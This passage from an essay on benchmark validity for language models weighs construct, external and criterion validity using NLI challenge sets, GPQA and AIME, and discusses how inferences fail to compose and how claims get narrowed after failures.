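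0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 20% = 89.3%

If 30% are misleading, it is

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 20% = 69%

The same failure therefore invalidates the claim in one case but not in the other. The insurer can use the challenge set to find a weakness, but it can learn how common such sentences are only from its own messages.

"Can judge entailment" is a claim about a construct, so it depends on construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues divide construct validity into structural validity (whether the test reflects the parts of the ability), convergent validity (whether its scores agree with other measures of the ability) and discriminant validity (whether it distinguishes the ability from others). The 20% is strong evidence against the claim, because anyone who can judge entailment should see that "The judge thanked the nurse" does not entail "The nurse thanked the judge". The benchmark score evidently didn't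 distinguish this ability from noticing shared words.

| Claim | Validity mainly at stake | Does the 20% count against it? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 90% on this benchmark | Content validity and the conditions for generalisation | No | New pairs written in the same way, and a search for leaked items |
| Will score about 90% on our customers' text | External validity | Only if customers write similar sentences | A labelled random sample of customers' messages |
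| Can judge entailment | Construct validity | Yes, unless the challenge set is itself faulty | Varied tests of entailment, including pairs where shortcuts fail |

Salaudeen and colleagues consider a similar range of claims for GPQA, the set of very difficult science questions. Experts wrote the questions, which helps support the claim that a model with a high score can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that such a model has general reasoning ability is much harder to support. The GPQA paper doesn't compare scores with other reasoning tests, and it is unclear whether the questions measure reasoning or specialist knowledge.

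### Supported claims that do not join up

The developer might try to connect the claims by arguing that the benchmark shows the model can judge entailment, and that a model with this ability will work on customers' messages. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such a chain can fail even if there is good evidence for each link. In symbols,

Warr(C_1) ∧ Warr(C_2) ⇏ Warr(C_2 ∘ C_1)

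Warr means the evidence is good enough for the intended use. C_1 and C_2 are two inferences, and C_2 ∘ C_1 is the combined inference from the start of C_1 to the end of C_2. The crossed arrow means "does not imply".

Sometimes there is a gap between the two links. One of Reynolds's invented examples involves two studies. In the first, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a program that finds its own sources. Together, these results don't show that the reviewed drafts are reliable, because the program might overlook an important case on 20% of requests without inventing anything, and neither study would detect this.

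In other chains the links meet, but a difference between systems gets lost in an average. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft it writes and Z the state of the document after a lawyer has reviewed it. Then

P(Z|B) = Σ_d P(Z|D=d, B) × P(D=d|B)

A study that relates benchmark scores to defects in drafts can supply P(D=d|B). A study of lawyers' reviews usually supplies only P(Z|D=d), which averages review results over all the systems. We can safely use this average in place of P(Z|D=d, B) if the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether a review will succeed once we know the state of the draft.

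Suppose lawyers catch 98% of invented citations but only 50% of omitted cases. If a sixth of all defects are omissions, lawyers catch 90% of defects overall. But if 80% of the best-scoring system's defects are omissions, lawyers catch only about 60% of that system's defects. Both studies could be accurate, and anyone who combined them would still overestimate the share of that system's defects that the reviews catch.

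The insurer can avoid the chain by testing the model on a random sample of its own messages, which Reynolds calls "replacement". A good result would justify using the model on similar messages, but it would not show that the model can judge entailment in general.

### Did the benchmark measure the named ability?

If a benchmark never measured an ability, its scores gave no evidence that a model had it. A poor score on a challenge set then doesn't show that the ability failed to carry over to new data, although people often describe it that way. On this reading, many OOD failures are failures of construct validity.

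NLI provides some of the best evidence. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier never saw the first sentence of each SNLI pair, so it can't have been judging entailment, which is a relation between two sentences. The benchmark therefore rewarded something other than inference, a fault known as construct irrelevance. MNLI also contains very few pairs in which shared words point to the wrong label, so it leaves out part of the ability, a fault known as construct underrepresentation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers on evaluation in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and say that such cues let models succeed without the intended reasoning.

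Construct irrelevance can also lower a score, as when GPT-5 lost marks on MGSM for writing numbers in the French way.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the most extensive evidence on how benchmarks are built in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 for new language-model benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to help with the screening. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the remaining 445 papers.

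Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. So about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Benchmark creators often chose test items for convenience. In 12.3% of cases, they used only data that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they relied partly on such data.

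Convenient data can misrepresent an ability in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers. The benchmark did not test that part of mathematics, even though a model that later failed on large numbers might seem to have an OOD problem.

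Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite this review and argue that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review doesn't support that strong a conclusion. A benchmark can measure an ability well even if its creators published no evidence that it does. The experts' judgements were also only moderately consistent, with an average agreement of 0.524 on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. The review also doesn't count how many OOD failures result from poor construct validity.

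The construct reading works best for claims about an ability that should apply whatever the wording, such as recognising entailment. It works less well for Harkare and colleagues' film-review classifier. If a company claimed only that this classifier recognises sentiment in film reviews, its low score on tweets wouldn't show that the film-review test had measured something else.

### Defining the ability

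We can't say that a benchmark failed to measure reasoning without knowing what reasoning is. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that argument-based accounts offer too little help with this because they concentrate on whether a conclusion follows from a score and leave the ability itself vague. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need something more.

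Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's original proposal, the nomological network. This is a set of expected relations between an ability, other abilities and the results of particular tests, and the ability gets its meaning from its place in the network. In a well-established theory of human intelligence, for example, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers or solving a syllogism. Good reasoners should also have good working memory, but reasoning should be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would write down such expectations first, then build tests for each task and check whether models' scores fit the expectations.

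For entailment, a network might predict that a model with a high score on one well-made NLI test will do well on another, and that its accuracy won't depend on how many words the sentences share. The result on the challenge set conflicts with both predictions. Either a test is faulty or the network is wrong, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. Challenge sets can be faulty too, since a model might fail on one because of its odd, template-written sentences.

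Correlations between tests can also mislead. Scores on two NLI datasets may correlate only because the datasets share a shortcut. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even tests of unrelated abilities may correlate. A network based on human psychology also may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that it might need revision, but thinks it is a sensible starting point because people understand words such as "reasoning" by analogy with other people.

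The criticism does less damage to argument-based validity than it might seem. Freiesleben and Zezulka's joint paper already allows an argument to include a theory of the ability among its assumptions. Reynolds replies that the criticism doesn't apply to an argument that makes no claim about an ability, such as one based on a local sample of messages. Even defining and measuring an ability well wouldn't show that a particular product works in a particular office.

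### Narrowing a claim after a failure

If validity is a property of claims, a developer can escape any failure by changing the claim. After the challenge set result, the claim that a model "can judge entailment" might become "can judge entailment unless shared words mislead it". If the model then fails on double negatives, the developer can exclude those too. Eventually the claim is only that the model gets right the pairs it gets right, which no result could refute. The last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, in which researchers narrow a conclusion to fit the evidence, seems to invite this.

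But they also require researchers to check the narrower conclusion again. On ImageNet, it was reasonable to retreat from claims about error rates to claims about rankings because the rankings held up on other image collections. A narrower claim about entailment would similarly need testing on new pairs that the developer hadn't used to decide how far to narrow it. The original claim would still have been wrong, and an honest report would include it.

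A narrower claim is also less useful. An insurer that needs to process every message gains little from a model that works only when shared words aren't misleading. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. To decide that, regulators need to know what a model can do, and a 90% score on one benchmark would be of little use to them alone.

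### Overlapping types of validity

A second objection is that the types of validity overlap. The claim about customers' text could come under external validity, because it concerns a new setting, or under criterion validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues define as whether a measurement predicts another outcome or agrees with an established standard. The choice depends on whether we regard judging customers' messages as the benchmark's task in a new setting or as a different task.

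Researchers also use the same terms differently. According to Freiesleben, machine-learning researchers often call agreement between two benchmarks for the same task "external validity", while Cronbach and Meehl would have called it concurrent validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that extrapolation and conceptualisation can often count as a single step. Dhar and colleagues list construct validity and dataset artefacts as separate concerns, although an artefact that lets a model succeed without the intended ability also threatens construct validity.

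Messick treated every type of validity as part of construct validity. On that view, all OOD failures that undermine a claim would be construct validity failures, including the film-review classifier's failure on tweets. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the types separate because different claims need different evidence. For example, an insurer that only wants to know how often a model will be right about its messages can find out by labelling a few hundred of them, without a theory of entailment.
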